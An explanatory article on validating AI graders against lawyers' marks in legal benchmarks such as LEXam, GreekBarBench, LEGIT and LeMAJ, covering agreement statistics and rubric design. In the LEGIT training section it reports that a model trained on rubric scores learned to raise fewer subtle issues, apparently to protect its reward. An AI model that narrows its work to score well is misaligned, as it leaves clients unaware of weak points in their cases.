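When lawyers disagree on a criterion, researchers can take the majority mark, ask another expert, or have the lawyers discuss it until they agree. Discussion works well for correcting careless mistakes, but less well for borderline legal questions, where a junior lawyer may defer to a senior one.

Adjudication can greatly raise the grader's agreement with the lawyers' marks even if the grader does not change. In the earlier case, the lawyers and the grader each err independently on 11 percent of criteria, so any two of them agree on about 80 percent. If discussion removes all of the lawyers' errors, the grader agrees with the final marks 89 percent of the time. Comparing this with the 80 percent agreement between lawyers before discussion would make the grader look much better than a lawyer, although it errs as often as each lawyer did then.

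Dropping the disputed criteria has a similar effect. In the example with 100 criteria, the grader matches 70 of the 80 marks the lawyers agree on, or 87.5 percent, compared with 80 percent across all 100. The same calculation would raise o4-mini's agreement in PRBench from 80.2 to about 88 percent.

Researchers who adjudicate should therefore keep the original marks, calculate the baseline from them, and report how many criteria the lawyers had to settle. The lawyers should not see the grader's marks or explanations until they have finished, since these could sway a discussion as well as a single lawyer.

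#### How factual the criteria are

Raters should agree more easily on whether an answer contains a particular fact than on whether its reasoning is sound. In one LexRubric task, a criterion requires the answer to cite Article 456 of the Chinese Civil Code and state that a lien takes priority over an earlier mortgage or pledge. Raters can check both points by reading the answer. In another task, a criterion penalizes an answer that treats a series of payments as a loan without questioning that view. Raters may differ on how much doubt the answer must express to avoid the penalty.

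DLawBench allows a rough comparison, because its inquiry criteria mainly require raters to check whether the model asked a question. The experts agreed slightly more often on inquiry criteria (90.4 percent) than on issue criteria (88.2 percent), but the confidence intervals overlap. The panel agreed with the majority more often on issue criteria. The difference between the two sets of criteria is therefore too small to explain why DLawBench's figures are so much higher than PRBench's.

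Even narrow criteria can leave room for judgment. Chen and colleagues print the grader's marks on an answer about whether two men in a counterfeit-cigarette business had committed the crime of illegally making or selling registered trademark labels. One criterion requires a clear conclusion that neither had, and says a conditional conclusion does not count. The grader marked this criterion "met", although the answer concluded that the men would usually not be guilty unless further evidence showed that they took part in making or trading the labels.

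Another criterion requires the answer to mention that the men may be suspected of selling counterfeit goods or counterfeiting a trademark. The answer explained that their conduct fitted those crimes better, but the grader marked the criterion "not met" because the answer did not directly state that the men might be suspected of them. The grader accepted a qualified conclusion on one criterion but required nearly exact wording on the other, and a lawyer could reasonably give the opposite mark on both.

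Mistakes like these can make a grader too lenient or too strict. The lawyers in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* were stricter than the graders, which sometimes accepted a similar but legally different concept as a match. Researchers should therefore report each rater's pass rate along with the agreement figure.

Criteria that bundle several requirements cause further disagreement, because one rater may insist on every part while another accepts most of them. Chen and colleagues see this as a weakness of *PLAWBENCH* (2026), another Chinese benchmark, and aimed to limit each LexRubric criterion to one requirement. Some still contain more than one, such as the Article 456 criterion, which requires both a citation and a statement of the rule.

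LexRubric's figures also apply only to criteria that had already been filtered. Before the validation study, the researchers scored answers from a large, a medium and a small model of the same family. They flagged tasks on which the larger models did not score clearly better, used an AI system to help repair vague or overly broad criteria, and had legal experts approve the changes. They dropped tasks that still failed to separate good answers from bad ones. A grader would probably agree less with lawyers on a rubric that had not gone through these steps.

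#### Whether the jurisdiction is fixed

Limiting tasks to one jurisdiction does not guarantee high agreement between a grader and experts. All of LexRubric's tasks concern Chinese law, while PRBench's cover 114 countries and dependencies, yet the grader's kappa with experts is 0.589 in LexRubric and 0.603 in PRBench. If unclear jurisdiction were a major cause of disagreement, LexRubric should have the higher kappa. However, the studies used different graders and answers, so this comparison doesn't show that jurisdiction is unimportant.

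One likely reason is that the rubric writer has usually decided which law applies before anyone marks an answer. PRBench requires every criterion to contain all the information needed to score a response. A California lawyer and a Texas lawyer can both check whether an answer "states that California voids employee non-competes", even if the question never names a state. They need to know the jurisdiction only if the criterion doesn't specify the law, for example by asking for "the correct legal test".

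A rubric can still be unfair when the question doesn't state a jurisdiction, because its writer may have assumed a state that the client doesn't live in. Agreement figures don't reveal such flaws. LexRubric tries to prevent them with a shared standard for questions that depend on an unstated jurisdiction, which rewards answers that avoid unsupported assumptions about the applicable law.

### Private benchmarks

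Scale Labs publishes both the grader's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with each other, so readers can compare the two. It is less clear whether Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, and Vals AI, which evaluates models, have published similar figures for their graders.

Akyürek and colleagues list the tasks and rubrics of Harvey's BigLaw Bench as private. They list Vals AI's CorpFin, which tests how well models understand long credit agreements, as closed. Outsiders can't validate a grader on tasks and rubrics they can't see, so they depend on the companies to release a figure for the grader's agreement with lawyers, the lawyer baseline, and an explanation of how the lawyers marked.

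According to Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench*, Harvey supplied some BigLaw Bench tasks to outside researchers for a study in which the same expert gave each item a rubric score and a preference judgment. Researchers can use those scores to test any grader against experts, but the results would not apply to Harvey's own grader unless they tested it.

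## Validating scores given to a whole answer

A lawyer who gives a whole-answer score decides for herself how much to deduct for a missed deadline, whether a good argument makes up for a wrong citation, and what a 7 means, so two lawyers can notice exactly the same faults and still give different scores. In criterion-by-criterion marking, a lawyer makes many small yes-or-no decisions, and a formula turns them into a score.

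### Order and level

Suppose two lawyers score four answers from 0 to 10:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lawyer | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Second lawyer | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 |

They put the answers in the same order, but the second lawyer always gives two points less, a difference that a rank correlation misses.

Validation studies of whole-answer scores often report three measures, which treat this difference in level differently. Pearson's correlation, r, shows how closely one set of scores follows the other along a straight line. It is 1 here, because a constant gap has no effect on it. The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap, here 2 points. Quadratic weighted kappa squares each gap, so a four-point gap counts four times as much as a two-point gap, and it responds to both order and level:

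**quadratic weighted kappa = 2 × r × s₁ × s₂ ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)**

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two lawyers' scores, and m₁ and m₂ are their averages. Both standard deviations are about 2.24, so kappa is 10 ÷ 14, or 0.71. If the second lawyer's scores were shifted to have the same average as the first's, kappa would be 1.

### Three experts and 50 Swiss exam answers

Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) built *LEXam*, a benchmark from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich, with model answers written by professors. To validate their grader, they randomly selected 50 open questions, 37 in German and 13 in English, each with one language model's answer.

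Three legal experts scored the answers from 0 to 10 without seeing one another's scores. An answer that fully matched the professor's earned 10 points, and one that covered about half the relevant content earned 5. Each expert spent about ten hours scoring, or 12 minutes per answer. All three hold a Swiss master's degree in law and have finished or are working on a doctorate. They are coauthors of the paper, and their stated qualifications don't show that they practice law.

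| Experts compared | Pearson's r | Quadratic weighted kappa | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.74 points |
| Pair 2 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 1.96 points |
| Pair 3 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 2.14 points |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.49 | 1.95 points |

Pair 3 has the highest correlation and also the largest average gap. If these two experts' scores had the same average and spread, their kappa would have been 0.75, the same as their correlation. A difference in averages alone would have to be about 1.15 standard deviations, or roughly two points, to lower kappa to 0.45. One expert was probably much stricter than the other, although they largely agreed on which answers were better.

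Fan and colleagues describe the average kappa of 0.49 as substantial agreement, but it is only moderate on Landis and Koch's scale. The correlation of 0.70 is also partly due to the choice of answers. The sample included some from deliberately weak models, and experts agree more easily on how to rank answers when a few are obviously bad.

### How the LEXam grader works

Two coauthors with doctoral-level legal training wrote the grader's instructions and revised them in a pilot until they were satisfied with GPT-4o's grading. The grader receives the question, the professor's answer and the model's answer, explains its assessment, and gives a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

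The instructions for the grader and the experts differ on how to treat content that is not in the professor's answer. The grader should generally penalize such content unless the grader is certain that it is correct and relevant. The experts received a summary sheet with the instruction not to penalize additional content if it was legally sound. They also saw the grader's instructions, so they may have applied either rule.

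Fan and colleagues give the instructions to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B and keep the lowest of the three scores. They chose the minimum partly because models tend to favor their own answers and those of related models, and a generous score has no effect if another model gives a lower one. The minimum also corrects for general leniency. GPT-4o alone scored the 50 answers 1.19 points higher than the experts' average. Across the whole benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers average 82.2 out of 100 when GPT-4o grades alone and 67.4 when the lowest score counts.

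### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators, the people who label or score items in a study. Fan and colleagues applied it to their grader in these steps:

1. Leave out one expert, and average the other two experts' scores for each answer.
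2. Check whether the grader's score or the left-out expert's score is closer to that average. The closer one wins the answer.
3. Count the wins over all 50 answers. The share that the grader wins is its advantage probability.
4. Record each answer as +1 or −1 depending on who won, and use a one-sided t-test to check whether the grader's lead is larger than chance would explain.
5. Repeat the comparison with each of the other experts left out, and adjust the p-values because there are three tests instead of one.
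6. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of experts over whom the grader has a significant lead. The grader passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

For example, if two experts score an answer 4 and 7, their average is 5.5. If the left-out expert gives it 8 and the grader gives it 6, the expert is 2.5 points from that average and the grader is 0.5 points from it, so the grader wins this comparison.

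The test also has a tolerance setting, which gives the grader a head start. Fan and colleagues set it to zero for their main result:

| Expert left out | Grader wins | Expert wins | Grader's share | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 36 | 14 | 72% | 0.002 |
| Expert 2 | 34 | 16 | 68% | 0.009 |
| Expert 3 | 37 | 13 | 74% | 0.001 |

The grader has a significant lead over all three experts, so its winning rate is 1. With 50 answers and no tolerance, 32 wins against each expert would have been enough.

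Whether a weaker grader passes can depend on the tolerance. Fan and colleagues tested a grader that combined only DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, and it won 61 percent of comparisons on average. At zero tolerance it did not have a significant lead over any of the three experts, but at a tolerance of 0.15 it passed against all of them.

Calderon and colleagues count a tie as a success for both sides. In LEXam the wins always add up to 50, so either there were no ties or all of them were counted for one side only. Ties should be common, because the scale has only 11 grades and a tie occurs whenever the grader and the left-out expert give the same score. If ten of the grader's 36 wins over Expert 1 were really ties, counting them for both sides would make the result 36 to 24 and reduce the grader's lead from 22 answers to 12.

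The test needs many answers per expert. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) used it in a study where 288 people each rated only ten pairs of texts. The tests for each person had too little statistical power for the winning rate to be informative, so the paper relies on the advantage probability instead.

### From winning to replacing

Fan and colleagues conclude that their grader is a statistically justified replacement for experts on open questions. The grader won its comparisons with individual experts because its scores were usually closer to the other experts' average than the individual expert's scores were. Whether that justifies replacing the experts depends on how the grader's scores came to be closer.

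A grader can win comparisons by giving scores near the middle. Fan and colleagues tested imaginary graders that give every answer the same score. One that always gives 3 wins 50.7 percent of comparisons, and so does one that always gives 4. Neither passes the test, because the lead is not significant. But a constant score is about as close to two experts' average as the third expert's score is, which shows how far apart the experts' scores are.

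Averaging several graders produces the same advantage, though less obviously. This is an arithmetic argument, not a finding from LEXam. Suppose every answer has a right score, and experts and models all make independent errors of the same typical size that follow a bell curve. A single model would then be interchangeable with an expert and win half the time.

| Grader | Comparisons it wins |
|---|---|
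| One model, as error-prone as an expert | 50% |
| Average of three such models | 60% |
| A grader without errors | 70% |

The average of three models' scores wins 60 percent of its comparisons with an individual expert, although none of the three models is better than an expert. This result would often fall short of statistical significance with 50 answers but would usually reach it with 200. Part of the lead comes from comparing an average with an individual, and the average of three experts' scores would have the same advantage over a fourth expert.

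This objection applies less to LEXam than it may seem, because its grader uses the lowest of three scores rather than their average. Single models also passed. Claude 4 Sonnet won 78 percent of comparisons and Gemini 2.5 Pro won 76 percent, so averaging can't explain their success.

These figures are nevertheless suspiciously high. In the calculation above, even an error-free grader wins only 70 percent of the time, so at least one of the assumptions doesn't hold for LEXam. Differences in strictness are a likely reason. If one expert is strict and another is generous, a grader whose strictness falls between theirs has an advantage over both, even if it is no better at recognizing good legal work. The grader and the experts also worked from the same model answers and similar instructions, which may have led them to make the same mistakes.

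One reply to these objections follows from the definition that Calderon and colleagues use. They exclude one annotator and estimate how likely the grader is to align with the rest at least as well as that annotator does. The test thus measures alignment with a group, and it holds the grader and the excluded expert to the same standard. If a researcher hires experts to find out what experts as a group would say, a grader that comes closer to the group than a single expert does is the better choice, whether it gets there through legal insight or by avoiding extreme scores.

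That is a good defense of using the grader in place of one expert, but not in place of the whole panel, because an average of three experts is also more reliable than any one of them. The defense also assumes that the panel's average is worth matching, which is doubtful when the experts are divided. For example, three experts might give an answer 8, 8 and 2 because two accept its reading of a statute and the third thinks the reading is wrong.

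| Expert left out | Average of the others | Expert's distance | Distance of a grader that gives 5 | Distance of a grader that gives 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first, who gave 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The second, who gave 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The third, who gave 2 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

A grader that gives a 5 beats every expert, although none of them considers the answer mediocre. A grader that agrees with the majority beats only the third expert and ties with the other two. This happens because the graders are judged by their distance to an average. When annotators choose between categories, *STATe-of-Thoughts* uses the share of remaining annotators who gave the same answer as the score, so choosing a compromise does not improve the score.

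Three experts is also a small sample, so the winning rate can take only four values (0, one third, two thirds and 1). One unusually strict expert affects all three comparisons, once as the expert left out and twice as one of the two experts averaged. The p-values, like confidence intervals computed by resampling tasks, account for uncertainty from the choice of answers but not from the choice of lawyers.

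Fan and colleagues also compared 12 graders on the same 50 answers and adopted the cheapest combination that beat all three experts at zero tolerance. They used those same answers to find that taking the minimum worked best. Testing the grader on new answers would show how much of its lead over the experts remains.

The result is also limited to answers written by language models. When Fan and colleagues had the grader score answers written by people, its scores matched the experts' less closely. Students write concisely under time pressure, and the grader's instructions were designed for model output. A law school could not rely on this validation to justify using the grader to mark its students' exams.

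### Separate scores for separate qualities

A researcher can keep the scale but give up the single number. Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues (2025), in *GreekBarBench*, took questions from the Greek bar exams, whose official examiners give one score from 1 to 10 without explicit guidelines. The benchmark replaces it with three scores from 1 to 10, and the final score is their average:

- Facts: how well the answer understands the facts of the case.
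- Cited articles: whether it cites the right statutory articles and interprets them correctly.
- Analysis: how well it applies the articles to the facts.

In one question, a dermatologist's assistant burns a patient's face with acid from a mislabeled bottle, and the answer must explain who is liable. An answer that names both the assistant and the dermatologist but omits the article on employers' liability would lose points mainly for its citations, but a single score would not show that.

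Two licensed Greek lawyers with practical experience scored five models' answers to each of 87 questions on three qualities, which makes 435 answers and 1,305 scores. Their Krippendorff's alpha, averaged over the three qualities, was 0.74. If Chlapanis and colleagues weighted disagreements by the square of their size, this alpha is close to a quadratic weighted kappa, and the Greek lawyers agreed much more than the Swiss experts did (0.49). Scoring narrower qualities may have helped. But the same lawyers also advised on the scoring system and marked the important passages in the model answers, so they shared an understanding that outside lawyers would lack. The average alpha also doesn't show whether they agreed less on analysis than on citations.

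Chlapanis and colleagues published the lawyers' scores as a separate benchmark for comparing graders, so that anyone can test a new one without hiring lawyers. Its measure is soft pairwise accuracy, which checks whether a grader ranks models as the lawyers do and with similar confidence. For each pair of models, a statistical test on the lawyers' scores gives a p-value for the hypothesis that one model is better than the other, and the same test on the grader's scores gives another. The grader's credit for that pair is

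**credit = 1 − |lawyers' p-value − grader's p-value|**

and soft pairwise accuracy is the average credit over all pairs. If the lawyers' p-value is 0.03 and the grader's is 0.40, the grader earns 0.63 even if it prefers the same model, because the lawyers' scores clearly separate the two models and its own scores barely do.

Each grader worked first with basic instructions and then with the passages that the lawyers had highlighted in the model answers. These four of the seven graders show how differently they responded:

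| Grader | Basic instructions | With highlighted passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.723 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 | 0.855 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.819 | 0.749 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.542 | 0.372 |

The highlighting helped GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini but made the two weaker graders worse, so a validation result applies to the combination of model and instructions. A grader that was undecided about every pair would score at least 0.5, so GPT-4.1-nano's score of 0.372 means it sometimes confidently ranked models in the opposite order from the lawyers.

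Chlapanis and colleagues report a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.856 between GPT-4.1-mini and the two lawyers' combined scores, and 0.85 between the lawyers themselves. The two figures are not directly comparable, because combined scores, like a majority mark, are easier to match than one lawyer's scores. Soft pairwise accuracy, like a rank correlation, also ignores whether the grader's scores are higher or lower overall than the lawyers'.

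In *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models draft the judgment of a Chinese appeal court from the first court's judgment and any new facts. The grader, DeepSeek-V3.2, gives each draft four scores from 0 to 5. Four legal experts reviewed the drafts for 50 cases, and Yang and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between their scores and the grader's:

| Quality | Spearman correlation |
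|---|---|
| Verdict matches the court's actual decision | 0.770 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.710 |
| Application of the law | 0.630 |
| Facts | 0.453 |

The verdict has the highest correlation and the facts the lowest, although both are fairly easy to check. The scoring rules may explain this. A draft that decides the appeal the wrong way automatically gets 0 for its verdict, which spreads the scores widely. The scores for facts probably vary less, because any draft that recounts the original facts but misses the new evidence gets a 2 or a 3. When most scores are close together, small differences in judgment change the order of the drafts, which lowers the correlation.

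All four correlations have p-values below 0.001, which shows only that they are above zero. With 50 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the facts score's correlation of 0.453 runs from about 0.2 to 0.65. Readers would also need the correlation between the experts' own scores to judge whether 0.453 is low for this task. Yang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.827 elsewhere, but it measures agreement on labeling real court documents, not on scoring drafts.

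The experts and the grader also differed on whether a case was a reversal. Their kappa was 0.452, which Yang and colleagues call substantial. If both labeled half the cases as reversals, they disagreed on about 14 of the 50.

A study from Bologna on asylum cases also scores whether an answer is true separately from how well it is reasoned. A single score could be the same for a correct conclusion reached through a bad argument and for a well-argued mistake. The study's four experts agreed 75.7 percent of the time, which is not comparable with the correlations above.

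### Points for single statements

*SteuerLLM* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) collected 115 questions from German university tax exams and divided each reference solution into legal statements worth a fixed number of points. A grader compares the answer with one statement at a time and awards full or partial credit. The answer's score is the sum of these points.

Human markers in this study disagreed on individual statements, but their average marks correlated with the grader's at a Kendall's tau of 0.72. If there were no ties, the two sets of marks put 86 percent of pairs in the same order.

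Both findings can be true because errors cancel out in the total. Suppose an answer is marked on nine statements, each worth one point. A human marker accepts a vague reference to a statute that the grader rejects, and the grader accepts a rounded figure that the human rejects. They disagree on two statements but give the same total. A grader can therefore agree closely with humans on totals while marking many individual statements wrongly, which matters if a student receives those marks as feedback or a model learns from them.

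The number of questions can also mislead readers about how much evidence supports a total score. In Wind and colleagues' benchmark, three questions on tax procedure are worth 43 points each, while 56 questions on the fundamentals of tax law are worth about 5 each. Misjudging one large question can therefore change the total as much as misjudging eight small ones.

### When to average the experts

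Researchers can calculate how much easier it is for a grader to match an average of several experts than a single one. If the experts' scores are equally spread and every pair of experts has the same correlation r, then

**correlation with the average of k experts = correlation with one expert × √(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r))**

In LEXam, three experts (k = 3) gave scores that correlated at 0.70 with one another (r = 0.70). A fourth expert who correlated at 0.70 with each of them would correlate at 0.78 with their average. LEXam reports how well four single-model graders correlate with the experts' average, and these correlations should be compared with 0.78. On the 37 German answers they range from 0.72 to 0.84, about what another expert would achieve if the three experts agreed equally well in both languages. On the 13 English answers they range from 0.88 to 0.94, but the margins of error are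 wide because there are so few answers.

Averaging experts' scores is legitimate when the experts are trying to measure the same thing and differ mostly by chance. If one overlooks a good point and another overlooks a bad one, the average is closer to the right score than either expert's. Averaging also works when experts differ in strictness, provided each expert scores every answer. The average may not match any one expert's strictness, but the order of the answers is sound. If the experts divide the answers among themselves, a strict expert lowers the scores of the answers she receives, and researchers have to correct for this before comparing scores.

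An average of conflicting legal opinions is harder to defend. In the earlier example of the sales manager's non-compete clause, one lawyer might give the model's answer an 8 because she agrees that the statewide limit is too broad, while another gives it a 2 because he thinks a court would enforce it. The average is 5, the same as for an answer that both lawyers consider half right. Training a grader to give the first answer a 5 does not train it to recognize whether the manager received good or bad advice.

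Researchers can distinguish these cases by publishing every expert's score for each answer, or at least the average and spread of the scores. They can then report the grader's results separately for answers that the experts scored similarly and answers that they scored differently. Fan and colleagues found that the grader's scores tended to differ more from the experts' scores on answers where the experts disagreed more with each other. The experts' comments on those answers would show whether the grader had made a mistake or had taken one side of a real legal dispute.

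## Does splitting an answer into smaller questions raise agreement?

Researchers often divide legal answers into small questions because they expect lawyers to agree more easily on them. The argument has three premises:

1. A small factual question leaves less room for judgment than a score for a whole answer.
2. Two lawyers therefore agree more often on small questions.
3. The more the lawyers agree, the more firmly researchers can check a grader against their marks.

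The third premise follows from a limit described earlier. If two lawyers agree on 80 percent of yes-or-no marks, even the best possible grader can agree with them on only 90 percent on average. If they agree on 95 percent, the limit rises to 97.5 percent, and it becomes easier to tell an excellent grader from a fairly good one. Higher agreement helps only if the lawyers agree because they are right, since a grader can also match their shared mistakes.

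Experts marked individual criteria in PRBench and in LexRubric, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues. Neither study compares those marks with whole-answer scores for the same answers, so neither can show whether splitting raised agreement.

### How much judgment small questions leave

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a case from the Thai bar exam in which raters agreed on the facts but not on the score. Three examiners and three graders all noticed the same missing citation, but the marking rules did not specify which score band such an answer belonged in. One examiner read the rules strictly, the other two put the answer in a high band, and the graders chose a middle one. According to Nagl, the examiners' Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 overall and 0.75 where the rules were explicit.

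A rubric with fixed points would have settled the dispute in advance. Nagl also reports on a German mock exam in public law, where the spread between markers was 5.25 points in a group without a grading scheme and 2.94 points in a group with one. This supports the claim that lawyers agree more on smaller questions. But the scheme also set the points for each step, which may explain the improvement as much as the splitting does.

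### LEGIT: issues from court judgments

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* presents LEGIT, a benchmark in which models predict how Korean courts decided civil and administrative cases. A language model builds each rubric from the court's judgment by extracting the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion on each, then arranging them in a tree. The researchers corrected the trees for the 300 test cases by hand.

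In one case, the beneficiary of an accident policy sues the insurer. The claim that the insurer must pay is at the top of the tree. Below it is the issue of whether the death was an insured accident, which must be sudden, fortuitous and external. Further down is the dispute over whether an external event or an existing medical condition caused the death.

For each issue, a rater answers two questions: does the answer raise the issue, and does it reach the court's conclusion? The marks add up to a score out of 10:

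**score = 5 if the final order is right + 2 × share of issues raised + 3 × share of issues raised and decided correctly**

The shares cover only the issues below the top of the tree. If there are six such issues, an answer that gets the final order wrong, raises four issues and decides three of those correctly scores 0 for the order, 1.33 for the issues raised and 1.5 for the issues decided correctly, a total of 2.83.

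The researchers left out cases where judges have wide discretion, such as those on compensation for pain and suffering. This makes the court's conclusion a clearer standard, but agreement may be lower on legal work that requires more judgment.

Seven licensed Korean lawyers, split into two groups that had no contact with each other, marked answers to 44 problems with 300 issues in total. Both groups marked the same answers. The lawyers spent 12.78 hours altogether, or about 77 seconds per issue if each group marked every issue once.

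| Compared with the lawyers | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| The other group of lawyers | 0.87 |
| Five OpenAI and Google graders (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash) | 0.62 to 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.20 |

The lawyers agreed with each other much more than with any of these graders. Splitting an answer into smaller questions therefore did not make up for a weak grader, even though the rubric included the court's conclusion on every issue.

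The alpha of 0.87 is for the total scores, not for single issues, and half of each total depends on the final order. Suppose the models get the final order right half the time, both groups always agree on that, and the rest of the score has a standard deviation of 1 point. Alpha would then be about 0.86 even if the two groups' marks on the lower issues were unrelated. The lawyers probably agreed far better than that on the issues, but the published alpha doesn't show how well.

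#### Comparison with a single scale

The graders also gave each answer a single score from 0 to 10. They saw the full judgment and a description of what scores of 0, 3, 7 and 10 meant. All the graders agreed with one another more on the issue-based scores than on this scale.

No lawyer used the single scale, so the comparison doesn't show that splitting makes lawyers agree more. LEGIT's fixed formula may explain part of the graders' improvement, because the single scale leaves each grader to decide how much to deduct.

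#### What the graders got wrong

When Gemini 2.0 Flash disagreed with the lawyers, it usually gave credit that they had refused. It accepted legal concepts that were similar but not identical to those in the rubric. The instructions include several pairs of concepts that a rater must keep apart, such as ownership and possession. A tenant possesses an apartment without owning it, so an answer that confuses the two may reach the wrong result.

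The lawyers were stricter than the graders, even though the researchers asked the graders to be very strict about legal terms and told the lawyers to be generous when deciding whether an answer had raised an issue. Differences in the instructions therefore do not explain the graders' leniency. A small question can still require legal knowledge, because the rater has to know whether two concepts are equivalent.

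#### Training on the rubrics

The same researchers used LEGIT scores as the reward for training Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. Gemma 3 27B graded its answers during training, and Gemini 2.0 Flash graded them in the final test. The average score rose from 4.02 to 4.77, close to the 4.82 of the much larger Gemma 3 27B. A model whose reward depended only on the final order scored 4.31 and predicted that order less accurately than the model trained on the whole rubric.

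The rubric was a better reward than the outcome alone, but the model trained on it raised fewer issues than it had before training. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* suggests that the model learned to avoid subtle issues, because a mistake on one of them can lead to mistakes higher up the issue tree. The scoring formula does not directly reward leaving an issue out, since an answer that raises an issue and decides it wrongly still earns more for that issue than one that omits it.

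A client who relies on the trained model might get a correct prediction without learning about a weak point in her case. The researchers ran each training experiment only once. Lawyers did not mark the trained model's answers, so some of the gain could come from answers that lenient graders score too highly.

### LeMAJ: splitting the answer itself

LEGIT divides what an answer should contain, but a grader can also divide what the answer says. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), at Amazon Web Services and the legal AI company Robin AI, do this for questions about contracts in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*. Their grader receives the contract, the question and the answer, and needs no rubric or reference answer.

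The researchers asked four lawyers how they review a colleague's work. The lawyers described checking individual statements against the source and looking for omissions. LeMAJ imitates this by breaking the answer into "Legal Data Points", which are self-contained pieces of information, and giving each one a label. It also adds points that the answer should have included. One question in the paper asks about the payment terms of a service contract:

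| Data point | Label |
|---|---|
| Payment terms depend on the schedule in the statement of services | correct |
| The customer must pay invoices within 45 days of receiving them | correct |
| The order form may set different terms | irrelevant |
| Late payment may lead to suspension of services, unless the parties dispute the payment | missing |

A fourth label, "incorrect", marks factual errors and inventions. The labels produce two scores between 0 and 1. The score for correctness is

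**correctness = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect)**

The score for relevance combines precision, which falls when an answer includes irrelevant points, and recall, which falls when it omits important ones:

**precision = correct ÷ (correct + irrelevant)**

**recall = correct ÷ (correct + missing)**

**relevance = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

The answer about payment terms gets 1 for correctness and 0.67 for relevance. If a lawyer considers the order form relevant, three points are correct and relevance rises to 0.86, so one judgment about a small point changes the score by almost a fifth of the scale.

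#### Correlation with lawyers

Enguehard and colleagues tested LeMAJ on nearly 1,000 questions and answers about the company's own collection of contracts, and on 170 answers about contracts from the public benchmark LegalBench. Lawyers scored each answer for correctness and relevance on five-point scales. The table gives each method's Pearson correlation with the lawyers' scores. The other methods include measures of similarity to a reference answer and graders that don't use LeMAJ's data points.

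| | Proprietary contracts | LegalBench contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance, LeMAJ | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Relevance, best other method | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Correctness, LeMAJ | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Correctness, best other method | 0.16 | 0.20 |

LeMAJ has the highest correlation in every column, but most of its correlations are low. A correlation of 0.37 means its scores account for only about 14 percent of the variation in the lawyers' scores. The 0.70 correlation may be higher because the researchers added 20 deliberately wrong or partly wrong answers to the LegalBench set. Lawyers considered more than 90 percent of typical answers fully correct, so those answers alone give a grader little variation to match.

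The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. One competing correctness grader was prompted only to act as a legal expert and evaluate the answer's correctness. LeMAJ had detailed definitions as well as smaller questions, and either could explain its better results.

#### Agreement between lawyers

In a separate test, two lawyers scored 150 LegalBench answers on the five-step scales. Lawyers then assessed the answers from LeMAJ's list of data points, giving each point a label themselves. The agreement figures are the share of answers that received identical scores from both lawyers:

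| | Five-step scale | LeMAJ's data points |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 77% | 88% |
| Relevance | 53% | 54% |

Agreement on correctness rose for eight of the twelve contracts, stayed the same for three and fell for one. Agreement on relevance barely changed, which Enguehard and colleagues attribute to relevance being subjective.

The labels help explain the difference. In a reference set from the company's contracts, human experts labeled 901 points correct, 24 incorrect, 362 irrelevant and 857 missing. The irrelevant and missing labels, more than half of the total, are judgments about what belongs in the answer. Splitting an answer produces many small questions, but deciding whether a point is missing still requires this kind of judgment and is not a question of fact.

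Even the increase for correctness is hard to interpret because the two scores measure different things. On the five-step scale, a lawyer may lower the score for an omission or a vague statement. With data points, the score falls only if she labels a point incorrect, so two lawyers who find no false statement both give a 1. The figures also include chance agreement. If two lawyers each gave full marks to a random 94 percent of the answers, they would agree on about 89 percent.

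### More accurate or only more alike

A shared list of data points can make lawyers more accurate by making them check statements they might have skimmed. It can also make them overlook the same things. Suppose 10 of 100 answers contain a false statement. If two lawyers working independently each notice seven of the ten, they will disagree on about four answers.

Now suppose they work from a machine's list that leaves out the false statement in five of those answers, and they catch every false statement on the list. They agree on all 100 answers, but each catches five errors instead of seven.

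LeMAJ leaves out some of the statements in an answer. Of 212 labeling errors that Enguehard and colleagues examined, 41 were data points from the answer missing from the evaluation. Another 90 occurred because LeMAJ was too lenient about the level of detail.

The agreement test can't show whether the lawyers became more accurate, because it has no independent record of the errors in the answers. The 20 answers with deliberate errors would have been useful for this, but the test covered only the other 150. Researchers could give half the lawyers LeMAJ's list and the other half the plain answers, then count how many of the deliberate errors each group finds.

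Robin AI has a commercial interest in the result, since Enguehard and colleagues also propose using LeMAJ to decide which answers lawyers can skip. They estimate that this would save up to half of the review time on the company's contracts and about 30 percent on the LegalBench contracts. Outsiders can't check the results on the company's contracts, but the researchers published their data points for the LegalBench answers.

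### Separating the splitting from the content

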